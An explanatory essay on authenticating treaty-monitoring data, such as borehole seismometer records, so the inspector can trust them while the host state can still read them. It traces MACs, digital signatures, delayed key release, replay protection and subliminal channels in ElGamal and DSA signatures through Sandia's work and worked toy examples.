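# Monitoring data that the inspector can authenticate and the inspected state can read

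## The two demands on a monitoring device

Treaty monitoring means checking whether a state keeps to an agreement it has signed. Some of this monitoring relies on instruments placed on the state's own territory, and nuclear test bans are the standard case. A seismometer, which records ground motion, can detect a large underground explosion from far away, but small or muffled explosions are harder to detect. *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), by Sandia National Laboratories, the US weapons laboratory that built much of this equipment, put the station spacing needed to police a complete ban at 100 to 1,000 kilometers. In a country the size of the Soviet Union, that spacing requires stations inside the border.

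Sandia built such a station in the late 1970s, when negotiators were working on tighter limits for underground nuclear tests. The seismometers sat at the bottom of a borehole, and two propane tanks could run the equipment for about a year. The instruments in such a station are left in a country that may be testing nuclear weapons, with nobody from the other side present, and their data must cross ground that country controls before anyone else sees them. Much the same problem arises with cameras in nuclear plants and with recent proposals to check agreements about AI chips.

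The state with the borehole is the host. The party that wants the data, whether another state or an international body, is the inspector.

The inspector wants to know that the record is the one the instrument made. A host that has just set off a bomb could flatten the part of the seismogram that shows the explosion, invent a new one, or present an old recording from a quiet period as current (a replay). *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper by Sandia's Gustavus Simmons, lists the same threats as forgery, modification and retransmission. Simmons assumes that the sensor works and considers only what can happen to the data afterwards. The threat is practical. GCN (2021), a news site for government technology staff, reported that a Greek team could interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors.

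The host, by contrast, fears that the foreign-designed box it has let into its territory will send out more than the agreed measurement. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, concedes that this fear is reasonable, because one government office can use monitoring data to judge compliance while another uses them to aim missiles. Its example is President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" offer, which Moscow refused. Under the offer, each superpower would have let the other's reconnaissance aircraft fly over its territory. American bomber planners then lacked good target data on the Soviet Union, and the flights would have supplied them.

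It is hard to say how much of this was sincere. On SIPRI's reading, both superpowers sometimes proposed inspections knowing that the other side would reject them, and the United States might have been less keen on inspectors if Soviet officers had asked to tour Lockheed's secret workshops. This hardly matters to the designer of a monitoring station, because a host that can check for itself what data leave the station has lost its best excuse for refusing it, whether or not the excuse was sincere.

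### Encryption, and the SALT II clause on missile telemetry

The obvious way to protect data on a hostile line is to encrypt them so that only someone with the right key can read them. An inspector might also value the secrecy itself, because it keeps outsiders from reading the records and keeps the host from learning how small an explosion the station can detect, which would be useful to a host that wanted to cheat.

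But the host now cannot read the data leaving its territory and has to take the inspector's word for what they contain. A seismic channel that covers frequencies up to 40 hertz needs at least 80 samples a second. With the 20-bit digitizers that Sandia described, this comes to 1,600 bits a second, or roughly 17 megabytes a day from one sensor. A hidden microphone or radio receiver could use part of that capacity without the host knowing. SIPRI notes that states reserve the right to block intelligence gathering unrelated to their treaty obligations, but a host cannot exercise that right over data it cannot read.

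Encryption is also poorly suited to the inspector's own need, which is proof of origin. With many ciphers, someone who cannot read a message can still alter it, and the receiver decrypts the altered numbers without any warning. Ground motion in the host's own country is no secret from the host, so Sandia National Laboratories authenticated the seismic data without encrypting them and gave the host immediate access. The objection is only to encryption that keeps the host from reading the data. A host that reads the data first and runs the link itself has no reason to mind encryption against outsiders.

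Governments had already treated readability as a treaty matter by then. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers, and each side was to check the other from outside using its own satellites and listening posts. The listening posts collected, among other things, telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, thought the treaty's clause on telemetry was perhaps the first formal agreement between governments on cryptology.

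The Second Common Understanding to Article XV, paragraph 3, of SALT II lets each side choose how it sends its test telemetry, expressly including encryption. But neither side may deliberately deny telemetric information, for instance by encrypting it, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty" (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). People often remember the clause as a ban on all encrypted telemetry, and Carter encouraged this when he told Congress that the treaty would bar the encryption of "crucial missile test information".

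The rule therefore depends on what "impedes" means. The side that cannot read a transmission has to argue that the unreadable part would have mattered, and the side that can read it has good reason to disagree. Kahn reported that senators were already questioning this while the treaty was before them. Their concern was reasonable, since President Reagan cited encrypted telemetry from Soviet missile tests among the violations when he abandoned SALT II in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

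In SALT II the inspected state owned the transmitter and was tempted to encrypt its data, whereas at a borehole monitoring station the inspector is tempted to. A rule that the host can read everything before or as it leaves is also much easier to police than SALT II's rule against encryption that impedes verification. In proposals for monitoring AI, "telemetry" now means the reports a chip makes about itself, such as its identity or activity, rather than missile data.

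### Hash, MAC and digital signature

If the record is sent unencrypted, the inspector needs another way to check that nobody changed it. Cryptography provides a few ways to do this, which differ mainly in who could forge a record.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public algorithm computes it by turning a record of any length into a string of fixed length, about 512 bits in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990). Changing one bit of the record changes the hash, and finding two records with the same hash is practically impossible. But the algorithm uses no secret, so a host that alters a seismogram can compute the new hash and send that too. A hash therefore protects a record only if the inspector got the hash by a route the host could not tamper with.

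A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key that the device and the inspector share. The device computes a short tag from the record and the key, then sends the record unencrypted with the tag attached. The inspector recomputes the tag from the record received and checks that it matches the one attached. The host can read the record but, without the key, cannot compute the right tag for an altered one. If the tag is 32 bits long, for example, a blind guess succeeds about once in four billion tries. Sandia National Laboratories' borehole stations used this method. They tagged the data in one-second blocks and changed the key automatically from time to time, with enough keys stored for several years.

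Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. The inspector could therefore invent an incriminating record with a valid tag, and the host would have no way to show that the record was false. Giving the host the key would not help, since the host could then forge records too.

Digital signatures, which came out of the public-key cryptography that Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, split the key in two. The owner keeps one half, the private key, and publishes the other half, the public key. Knowing the public key does not let anyone work out the private one in practice. Omura describes signing as follows, with E for the operation that needs the private key and D for the one that undoes it with the public key:

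1. The signer computes the hash H of the message.
2. The signer computes the signature S = E(H) and sends the message together with S.
3. The receiver hashes the message that actually arrived.
4. The receiver computes D(S), which gives back the original H, and compares the two hashes.

If the two hashes match, the message has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it. This is how RSA works; other schemes use different arithmetic but give the same kind of assurance. Signing the hash instead of the whole message saves time because public-key operations are slow. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody can use that key to forge one. The checker needs to know that the public key belongs to the device in the borehole and not to a substitute. Omura also includes a time stamp in the signed data, because an old seismic record with a genuine signature would otherwise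 pass for a new one.

| What the device sends | Who can read the record | Who can check it | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record encrypted with a key that device and inspector share | The inspector | The inspector, and not reliably, since a cipher alone may not reveal changes | Anyone with the shared key; others may be able to alter it blindly |
| Plain record with its hash | Anyone | Anyone, but only against accidental damage | Anyone |
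| Plain record with a MAC | Anyone | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the shared key, including the inspector |
| Plain record with a digital signature | Anyone | Anyone with the public key, including the host | Only a holder of the private key |

The last row is the attractive option, especially for a treaty with many members. Under a MAC, every state that wanted to check the data would need the secret key, and could then use it to forge data. Draelos (1996), in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for multilateral regimes so that members could check the data without being able to forge it. Equipment that signs its data followed. Hart and Rembold, in *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, tested a borehole recorder for Sandia with its signing card switched on. They fed the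 recorder known electrical signals to see how well it digitized them, but did not test whether someone could defeat the signing.

Two doubts remain about the last row. First, whoever creates the private key can secretly keep a copy and forge signatures. Simmons's scheme at Sandia addresses this by having each party contribute its own part of the key. Second, the signature's bits look meaningless, so a device can hide a message in them.

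### Data authentication, equipment authentication and certification

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes two senses of "authentication". Equipment authentication gives the inspector confidence that the hardware and software report the true state of whatever they monitor. Data authentication assures the inspector that the data came from the specified equipment, within the designated time window, and that nobody altered them afterwards. Signatures and MACs address only data authentication.

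If someone gets into the borehole and turns the seismometer's gain down to a tenth of its setting, every later record will be wrong, even though it is correctly signed and unaltered since signing. A signature shows only that the signer had the private key, so the data can be trusted only if the key stays inside an instrument that no one has tampered with. Sandia National Laboratories therefore put the authentication circuits at the bottom of the hole next to the seismometers, wrapped them in a radiation shield against probing, and designed them to destroy the stored keys if anyone tried to raise the package. Detecting subtler tampering is still a research problem. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory project page, lists a January 2026 paper on detecting tampering in gamma-ray detectors by comparing one detector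 with another.

The host's demand is certification. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, start from a general definition of certification as an assessment of a system's security controls, then narrow it for treaties. The host wants assurance that an inspection will not release sensitive information about the treaty item or the facility around it, and that the equipment will not interfere with the facility's work.

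Nearly the same design rules satisfy both sides. The equipment should be simple, modular and fully inspectable, with no "black boxes", meaning parts that the other party does not understand. An encrypted output is a black box in this sense. The two sides conflict over who examines the device last in private, because a host that goes last could tamper with the device and an inspector that goes last could add a transmitter.

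MacArthur and colleagues propose to settle this by random selection. The two sides design the system together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for use and takes one or more others home to dismantle. Any left over go into storage under joint seal. The parties test the chosen copy together before using it.

How well this works depends on how many copies the host doctors and how many the inspector dissects. Suppose there are ten copies, the host has doctored five, and dissection always reveals the doctoring. If the inspector takes one copy home to dissect, a doctored device goes into use undetected about 28 percent of the time. If the inspector takes three, this happens about 6 percent of the time. The method therefore makes large-scale cheating risky, but a host that doctors only one copy still has a one in ten chance of getting it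 into use, however many of the others the inspector dissects.

The authors say that the operational practicalities of random selection "are not well understood", and that guarding the copies at every stage could become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement and do not consider an uncommitted host, which is a large omission.

Their worked case is harder than the borehole in one respect, because a detector that measures a nuclear warhead collects data the host must keep secret even from the inspector. The system may therefore release only an agreed minimum, such as whether a quantity lies above a threshold. A seismometer's raw data need no such protection, and the host can keep checking them for as long as the station runs by reading what it sends.

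## Records the host can read and cannot forge

Before Sandia took up the seismic problem, proving where a message came from usually meant encrypting it. In one common US military procedure, the sender and the receiver hold sealed packets that contain the same random string of symbols. The sender opens a packet, adds the string to the end of an order and encrypts the two together. The receiver decrypts the order, opens the other packet and compares the strings. The encryption is essential because anyone who could see the string could cut it off a genuine order and attach it to a false one.

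Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, explains why Sandia could not do the same in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union had to be able to read everything a seismic station on its territory sent, but not forge a message that the United States would accept. According to Simmons, this was apparently the first application to need both. He calls the combination authentication without secrecy.

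### Sixteen zeros at the end of a block

The receiver of an authenticated message looks for something in it that the receiver already expects to find. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example small enough to follow step by step:

1. The device takes 48 bits of data and adds 16 zeros, which makes a block of 64 bits. Both sides have agreed on the zeros beforehand.
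2. The device transforms the whole block with a secret key into another 64-bit block, the cipher, and sends only the cipher.
3. The host applies a second key, which reverses the transformation but cannot perform it. The host reads the data, sees that the block holds nothing except data and zeros, and forwards the cipher.
4. The inspector applies the same reading key and accepts the message only if it ends in 16 zeros.

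There are 2⁶⁴ possible ciphers, and only 2⁴⁸ of them turn into a block that ends in 16 zeros. The transformation scatters these acceptable ciphers among the rest without any visible pattern. A cipher that the host makes up or alters is therefore acceptable with probability 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. With r expected bits, a blind forgery succeeds with probability 1 in 2ʳ. The transformation must mix the whole block. Otherwise the host could keep the part of the cipher that yields the zeros and replace the part that yields the data.

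The host can improve on these odds because it holds the reading key and can test guesses in private. Simmons says it cannot, which would be true if the host had to send each guess to find out whether it worked. After about 65,536 tries, which would take a modern computer seconds, the host would find a cipher that decrypts to a block ending in 16 zeros. The 48 data bits would be random, so the host could not choose the content of its forgery, but it could keep trying until the data looked like readings from quiet ground. Sixteen bits are therefore far too few to protect a station, though they are enough to explain the method.

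Each further expected bit doubles the number of tries the host needs, and the borehole design had many more such bits. Every message included the station's identification number, the date, the clock reading and a message number. The inspector knew roughly what all of these should be, so they served as redundancy as well as labels. With 80 expected bits, the host would need about 10²⁴ tries to forge a message.

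In this design, the reading key is public and the writing key is secret. This reverses the usual arrangement for sending secrets, in which anyone may encrypt and only one party can decrypt. Adleman and Rivest (1978) point out in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* that the reversal also requires that it be impractical to work out the writing key from the reading key. RSA has this property. In a toy version, both keys use the number 33, the device's secret exponent is 7 and the public exponent is 3. To send the value 4, the device computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The host computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Finding the 7 requires splitting 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for 33, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for a well-chosen number of several hundred digits. The Soviet Union would thus have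 had "the facility to read the encrypted language, but not to write it".

Later equipment usually sends the record unencrypted, with a digital signature of its hash. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a module that does this using the US government's Digital Signature Standard. The inspector checks the signature against the hash of the record received, so the zeros are no longer needed. With a modern 256-bit hash, the host has no realistic chance of finding a false record and signature that match, even by searching in private.

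The host can read a signed record without any key, but it needs the public key to check the signature. The signature is the only part of the transmission that looks random, and one that fails the check could be a hidden message. Under the original standard, a signature is 320 bits long, which adds 20 percent to a one-second block from the seismic channel of 1,600 bits a second. Signing a minute of data at a time cuts this to about 0.3 percent, but the host then has to wait a minute before it can check anything.

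### The key that arrives afterwards

In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, left the seismic data unencrypted and appended a short authenticator, now called a message authentication code (MAC). Nobody had yet published a public-key system, so they had to use the same key to create the authenticator and to check it. Banks later adopted nearly the same construction for electronic transfers.

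The host could read the seismic data as they went out, but it could not check the authenticator, because the key needed to check it would also let the host forge one. The inspector therefore handed over each key after the exchange. Until then, the host had to trust that the authenticator was not a hidden message. A 32-bit authenticator on every one-second block adds up to about 350 kilobytes of unchecked data a day.

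Adleman and Rivest describe a cruder version, which they tentatively attribute to Simmons. The station encrypts everything, the Soviet Union records the transmissions, and the United States surrenders the key at the end of each month. By then, the host would hold about 500 megabytes of data it could not yet read from a single sensor of the kind described above. According to Adleman and Rivest, the month's delay was apparently unsatisfactory, and handing over keys more often made managing them unacceptably risky.

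Simmons's remedy was to have the cryptographic algorithm generate keys in sequence, so that each short block of data could have its own. The inspector releases each key only after its block has arrived safely, because a host that had the key earlier could still alter the block. This reduces the host's wait to check a block to little more than a satellite round trip, roughly half a second. A hidden message could still get out during that interval, and the host would have grounds for complaint when it found the message but could no longer stop it.

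Simmons argues that the delayed check protects the host just as well as the authenticator protects the inspector. The host would have to work out the key from the data and the authenticator to forge a record, while a cheating inspector would have to find a key that makes a hidden message look like a proper authenticator for the data. Simmons treats these as the same hard problem, but he rightly questions whether the inspector's key is unique, putting a question mark after the word.

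For a given block, any 32-bit string is the correct authenticator under about one key in four billion. The Data Encryption Standard, the common cipher of the time, has 56-bit keys, so about 17 million of them would fit. The device could send a hidden message in place of the authenticator, and the inspector could then search for a key that fits and give the host that key instead of the real one. A computer can now try four billion keys in minutes. The inspector would lose authentication for that block, which it might accept. The host could prevent this by demanding a hash of every key before the device uses it.

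In a two-key system, the host has the reading key before the first message leaves. It can hold each transmission in a buffer, decrypt it, and forward it only when satisfied. The host therefore never has to send a message on trust, at least as far as the visible content is concerned, and it still cannot forge one.

Designers have applied the same sequence to warheads. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a "Red Box" that confirms that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs the data and gives them to the host, which reviews and forwards them to the inspector. The box uses both secret-key and public-key cryptography.

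### Auditing a camera in the home

Delayed keys are still useful where nobody can change how the data travel. The owner of an internet-connected camera is in much the same position as the host, because the vendor's device sits in the owner's house and sends encrypted reports to the vendor's servers. In *Trust but Verify* (2017), Wilson, Wahby and colleagues set out to let owners read these reports without letting them forge any. The devices use TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, in which both ends share the same session keys. An owner with the current keys could send false readings to the vendor, or a false unlock command to a smart lock.

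In their system, the auditor is a small computer on the home network that records the encrypted traffic. When the owner asks for an audit, the device switches to new keys and gives the auditor the old ones, which the auditor uses to decrypt the traffic it has stored. The device gets no notice of the audit until the owner asks for it.

The device may release the old keys only after it receives an authenticated acknowledgment that the server has stopped accepting them. If it closed the connection and published the keys without waiting, an attacker could block the closing message and continue the session with the server, posing as the device.

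Anyone who has an old key can also forge traffic from the period when it was in use. The device therefore signs each released key together with hashes of all the records that each side sent while that key was active. An auditor that receives the key late can then reject any records added in the meantime. On the small processor that Wilson and colleagues tested, the hashing increased the resources needed to encrypt and send data by about 22 percent. Each audit added roughly 1.5 kilobytes of traffic.

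They considered having the device send the auditor a separate copy of everything, but rejected this because a dishonest device could send the auditor a harmless copy and the vendor something else. A treaty has the same problem, because the host has to check the exact bits that leave the country, and a readable duplicate on a second line does not let it do that.

A released key might also be false, chosen so that the recorded traffic decrypts to something innocent. Wilson and colleagues have the auditor check that each decrypted record has a valid structure, and they argue that with modern ciphers nobody could feasibly find two keys that both pass. But such ciphers are usually designed to stop people without the key from forging messages, which does not by itself stop a key holder from preparing a message that opens under two keys. As with Simmons's authenticator, sending a hash of the key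 in advance would be a firmer safeguard.

Even if the owner asked for new keys every second, the auditor would always be slightly behind. This is probably good enough for consumer products, because a few surprise audits by a watchdog group could embarrass a vendor into behaving. Deterrence is less reassuring to a government worried about a military secret, so the check before forwarding matters more there.

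### Message numbers, clocks and silence

The signature on an old record remains valid, so the inspector also needs to know that a record is new. Simmons put a message number and a station number into each message. The message number prevents replay, because the inspector remembers the last number it accepted and rejects anything that is not higher. It also reveals losses, since two messages are missing if message 4,120 follows message 4,117. The station number prevents the host from presenting data from a quiet station as data from a noisy one.

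The counter has to keep its value through a power failure. If it restarts at zero while the key stays the same, every old record becomes usable again. A 32-bit counter that advances once a second lasts 136 years, so size is not a problem.

Numbering the messages does not by itself reveal delay, because a host could hold them all back for a day and then deliver them in order. To detect this, the inspector compares the time stamp in each message with the inspector's own clock. But the time stamp is accurate only if the device's clock is, and if that clock sets itself by a radio or satellite signal, the host may be able to imitate the signal.

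A later Sandia design signed the data together with a header containing a running count, the station's identifier, the public key and the alarm status. The alarm status lets the inspector see whether anyone has disturbed the equipment. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes stations in the test-ban network that keep equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch and send the switch's status with the recorded data.

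A missing number becomes apparent only when a later message arrives, so numbering alone cannot reveal that the messages have stopped. If a seismometer sends data every second, the inspector notices within seconds when nothing is coming. But if a camera records only when something moves, the inspector cannot tell a cut cable from an empty room. Such devices need a heartbeat, a short signed message with its own number and time stamp that the device sends on a fixed schedule even when it has nothing to report. If the heartbeat comes once an hour, a host can cut the line for most of an hour before anyone notices.

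In every version of the scheme, the host can still withhold data. A signature lets the inspector reject a false record, but it cannot make the host deliver a true one. The host controls the cable, and messages can also get lost in the buffer where the host checks them. The signature does prevent the host from passing off false records that show quiet ground. To hide an event, the host has to leave a visible gap in the data, which attracts attention if it comes at an awkward moment.

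A gap in the record does not prove anything, however, because lightning and power failures leave the same kind of gap as a deliberate interruption. If a treaty let a station be out of service for 1 percent of the time, the host could leave it off for more than three and a half days a year without breaking the treaty. A much shorter outage could hide the strongest signals from an explosion, which reach a nearby station within minutes.

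Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, proposed that stations store their data for a short time. An interruption on the line then need not lose data, because the station can resend the missing messages when the line is working again. A host that wants a permanent gap also has to explain why the stored copy is missing. Draelos also proposed public-key authentication for commands sent to a station. Without it, a forged command to stop recording would produce a gap that appeared to originate at the station itself.

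### What each side takes for granted

The inspector wants to conclude that the record shows what happened in the ground, and the host wants to conclude that only the agreed record left the country. Both conclusions depend on the cryptography, and each also requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that both sides can trust the device. The inspector must trust that the sensor measures what the treaty says it should and that the device signs what the sensor measured. Simmons assumed that the instrument worked, but a host can deceive it without touching the electronics. If the host holds a photograph in front of a camera, the camera will sign a genuine picture of the photograph. The host must trust that the device has no other way to send data out, such as a concealed radio transmitter, which no check on the cable would detect.

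The scheme also assumes that the writing key is secret. If the host extracts it, the host can forge any record it likes, with the right numbers and times, and the inspector cannot detect the forgery cryptographically. The borehole design therefore erases the key when someone disturbs the package. In the basic scheme, however, the United States would have known the key too, so the Soviet Union could have dismissed an incriminating record as an American fabrication.

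To check a decrypted message, the host must know what the message should contain. Simmons's claim that the host satisfies itself that the message is "precisely what he expected" holds for the zeros, the date and the station number, but not entirely for the measurements, because the last digits of a seismic reading are unpredictable noise. A device that hid other information in only the lowest bit of each sample could send 80 bits a second, or more than 800 kilobytes a day, in data that looked normal. The host can limit this by placing its own seismometer beside the foreign one and comparing the readings, though they will never agree to the last bit.

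If a message has several valid signatures, the device can pass information through its choice of signature, even when the host knows every bit of the data. The host will find nothing wrong, because each signature is valid.

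## Hidden messages inside a valid signature

The idea of hiding information in the choice of signature came out of a plan to count missiles. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. An attacker who knew which silos were full could aim at those alone. This time the United States was the host and the Soviet Union was the inspector.

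### A missile count among 1,000 silos

Klaus Schmeh, who writes about codes and their history, retold the story in 2018 on ScienceBlogs, drawing on a longer text by Simmons. Trucks would drive constantly between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummy loads, so that anything the Soviets learned about the missiles' positions would soon be out of date. Each silo would contain a sealed unit whose design both sides had agreed on. The unit would hold sensors to detect a missile, a self-destruct mechanism and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets.

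To count the missiles, the Soviets would query every silo and supply fresh numbers for each. The Americans would enter the numbers into the module and send back its answer, "missile" or "no missile", with a checksum that the Americans could not forge. More than 100 "missile" answers would mean that the United States had broken the agreement.

The checksum protected the Soviets against a false "no missile", but it also added a string of random-looking bits to every reply, in which a Soviet-built module could hide information. Ten hidden bits can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Even at one hidden bit per reply, this would take only ten rounds of queries. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that knowing the missiles' locations could have helped the Soviet Union to plan a first strike.

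According to Schmeh, the experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons saw the flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) replied that his method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

Parts of this history are doubtful. One of Schmeh's readers objected that SALT II did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wonders whether Simmons confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile of the time. Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the event and based its illustrations on old notes that he no longer understood. Anderson and colleagues tell a similar story, but they cite Simmons, so they do not confirm it independently.

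Each unit stored a serial number for its launch site, and only the Americans knew which number belonged to which site. Leaking the serial number alone would therefore not have revealed a location, and Schmeh does not explain how the module would have learned more. The cryptography does not depend on this account, and anyone can check it.

Simmons presented the idea publicly in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners. The warden carries their letters and lets them sign each one, but reads everything and refuses anything encrypted. The prisoners can still plan an escape, using what Simmons called a subliminal channel. Anderson notes in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the real application was sensors in each superpower's nuclear facilities, so the warden represents the state hosting the sensors.

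### One hidden bit from two keys

In the simplest subliminal channel, the device has two secret keys, but the host believes it has only one. The host's decryption key recovers the correct message whichever key the device used. The device encrypts with one key to send a hidden 0 and with the other to send a hidden 1. To read the hidden bit, the inspector decrypts the message, encrypts it again with both keys and checks which result matches the ciphertext that arrived.

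As a small example, suppose that the host reads a cipher by squaring it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The cipher 4 gives 16, and the cipher 7 gives 49, which also leaves 16. A device that has to send the message 16 can therefore send 4 for a hidden 0 or 7 for a hidden 1. The ciphers 26 and 29 also read as 16, so a choice among all four would carry two bits. If the divisor were hundreds of digits long, only someone who knew its factors could find all four.

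A host would become suspicious if it saw the same message arrive in two different forms, but this never happens because every message contains its own number and time to prevent replay.

This version of the channel weakens the inspector's protection against forgery. According to Simmons, each hidden bit removes one bit of authentication, because it doubles the number of ciphers that the inspector will accept. A message with r expected bits and l hidden bits therefore has r − l bits of protection. In the earlier example, with 16 zeros at the end of each block, ten hidden bits would raise a blind forger's chance from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64. A host with the reading key could notice this by decrypting random blocks and counting how many ended in 16 zeros. With 80 expected bits, ten hidden bits would leave 70, which is still far too many for the host to forge a message or notice the difference.

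### A worked example with ElGamal signatures

Simmons found a much larger channel, without that drawback, in digital signatures. His example was the signature scheme that Taher ElGamal had just devised, which relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can raise a number to a power and take the remainder after division by a large prime p, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the power from the remainder.

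The example below uses p = 23 and the base 5, both public. The device's secret key u is 7, and its public key is 17, the remainder when 5⁷ = 78,125 is divided by 23.

For each signature, an honest device draws a fresh random number that shares no factor with 22 (that is, p − 1). The signature is a pair of numbers, x and y, that depends on this random number as well as on the message. A rigged device uses the hidden message in place of the random number. To sign the visible message 9 and hide the number 3, it goes through these steps:

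1. It computes x = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10 after division by 23.
2. It looks for a y that makes 7 × 10 + 3 × y leave 9 after division by 22. The answer is y = 9, since 70 + 27 = 97 = 4 × 22 + 9.
3. It sends the message 9 with the signature (10, 9).

The host checks the signature with the public key. Both 17¹⁰ × 10⁹ and 5⁹ leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid and the host forwards it.

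An inspector who knows that u is 7 can undo step 2. Subtracting 7 × 10 from 9 gives −61, and adding 66, a multiple of 22, gives 5. The hidden number times 9 must therefore leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 22. Only 3 fits, since 3 × 9 = 27 = 22 + 5.

Hiding 5 instead of 3 would have produced the signature (20, 9), which passes the same check. An honest device that drew 3 at random would have produced (10, 9). So nobody can tell from the signature whether someone chose the number on purpose. The host could find the 3 here by trying small powers of 5, but this is infeasible with a prime of several hundred digits.

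In *Subliminal Channels*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Barrus (1993) worked a larger example with the prime 224,737, hiding the number 11,111 in a signature on 12,345. The discussion began with amateur radio, whose rules forbade encryption but allowed authentication codes. The borehole station works under much the same rule, which Barrus's example gets around.

### How much a signature can hide

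By Simmons's count, a signed ElGamal message takes about 3L bits to send when p is L bits long. L of these carry the message, another L protect it against forgery, and the remaining L do neither. A hidden message can use all of the remaining L bits, so the device can send as much information secretly as openly without weakening the inspector's protection against forgery.

Simmons later listed flaws in the ElGamal channel. The hidden number must share no factor with p − 1, which in the small example allows only ten values. The receiver cannot feasibly recover some of the hidden numbers that the device could send. The receiver must also know the device's secret key, and could therefore forge its signatures. This last flaw may not matter to a treaty inspector, because an inspector who supplied the device may have created its key.

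An inspector who rigged the device would also have to encrypt the silo number and pad it to full length before using it as the hidden number. If the device used a bare silo number between 1 and 1,000, the host could try all 1,000 powers and find the one that gives x. The host could then solve the equation in step 2 for the secret key and sign any record it liked.

In 1991 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which derives from ElGamal's scheme. It became the Digital Signature Standard, which the treaty-verification module described earlier used. In *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, Simmons (1994) called the DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". About 160 of a DSA signature's 320 bits can carry a hidden message that the receiver can easily read. A station signing once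 a second could leak about 1.7 megabytes a day, twice what it could hide in the lowest bit of each seismic sample.

That wide channel requires the receiver to know the secret key. Having the device generate its own key inside its sealed case and never release it would close the channel, and would also stop the inspector from forging records. But Simmons found two narrower channels in the DSA that don't require the receiver to know the key. Anderson and colleagues describe the general method for ElGamal signatures. The device draws random numbers until one makes the last few bits of the signature's first half match the hidden message. Ten bits take about a thousand tries on average, and each further bit doubles that number. In the other approach, the receiver does the searching. In a summary reproduced in May (1993), *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, Simmons says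 the total computation is about the same either way, so the choice depends on which end has more computing power. If a borehole instrument with a small processor sends its data to a laboratory, the laboratory would be better placed to do the searching.

A device that hides ten bits in each signature could leak a 160-bit key in 16 signatures. It would have to encrypt those bits, since the host can see them. Once the inspector had the key, it could read the wide channel, so keeping the key inside the device does not protect the host if the inspector built the device.

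Some people suspected that the DSA's designers had chosen it for its hidden capacity, but a senior NSA official denied this from the floor of the conference where Simmons spoke. Anderson and colleagues sided with the official and disputed that the DSA was the worst case. They showed that ElGamal's original scheme has an additional channel, which the DSA removes.

That channel exists because the arithmetic of ElGamal's scheme splits into separate parts, one for each factor of p − 1, and anyone can work out the secret numbers in the parts that belong to small factors. In the example above, p − 1 is 22, or 2 × 11. Raising the public key 17 to the 11th power and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 22 rather than 1, so anyone can see that the secret key is odd. With the first prime proposed for the DSA, an ElGamal signature could have carried about 352 hidden bits in this way, but this would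 have exposed more than two thirds of each key. The DSA avoids this leak by working only in a part whose size is a large prime.

Anderson and colleagues are right that the DSA is better than plain ElGamal on this point. But this helps the host little, because each DSA signature can still carry 160 hidden bits for anyone who has the key.

### Signatures that leave no choice

The cleanest remedy is a scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature, so the device has no choice to make. RSA can work this way. With the toy RSA key used earlier, which has modulus 33 and public exponent 3, the signature on a message is the one number whose cube leaves that message as the remainder after division by 33. By checking the signature, the host also confirms that the device could not have sent a different one, provided the host insists on a standard way of writing the number. Otherwise 37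 could pass for 4.

A rigged key could allow more than one valid signature on the same message. If the modulus is 91, nine numbers, including 1, 9 and 16, leave a remainder of 1 when cubed and divided by it, so a device could choose among nine signatures on the message 1. The host cannot see this from a large public key, but it can test for it by asking the device to sign random messages. In this example, only 15 of the 91 possible messages have a cube root, and the device cannot sign the others. With exponent 3, any key that allows a choice of signatures fails on at least about two thirds of random messages. If the host picks 20 random messages when the device is installed, a rigged key has at most about a one in 3.5 billion chance of signing them all.

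A 2,048-bit RSA signature on every second of seismic data would more than double the traffic, but signing a minute at a time adds only about 2 percent. The parties must also choose a version of RSA that adds no randomness to the signature. A common modern form mixes in a random value called a salt, usually about 256 bits long, which restores the hidden channel. The parties must check any other random values in a record for the same problem, including those that let a host black out part of a signed record.

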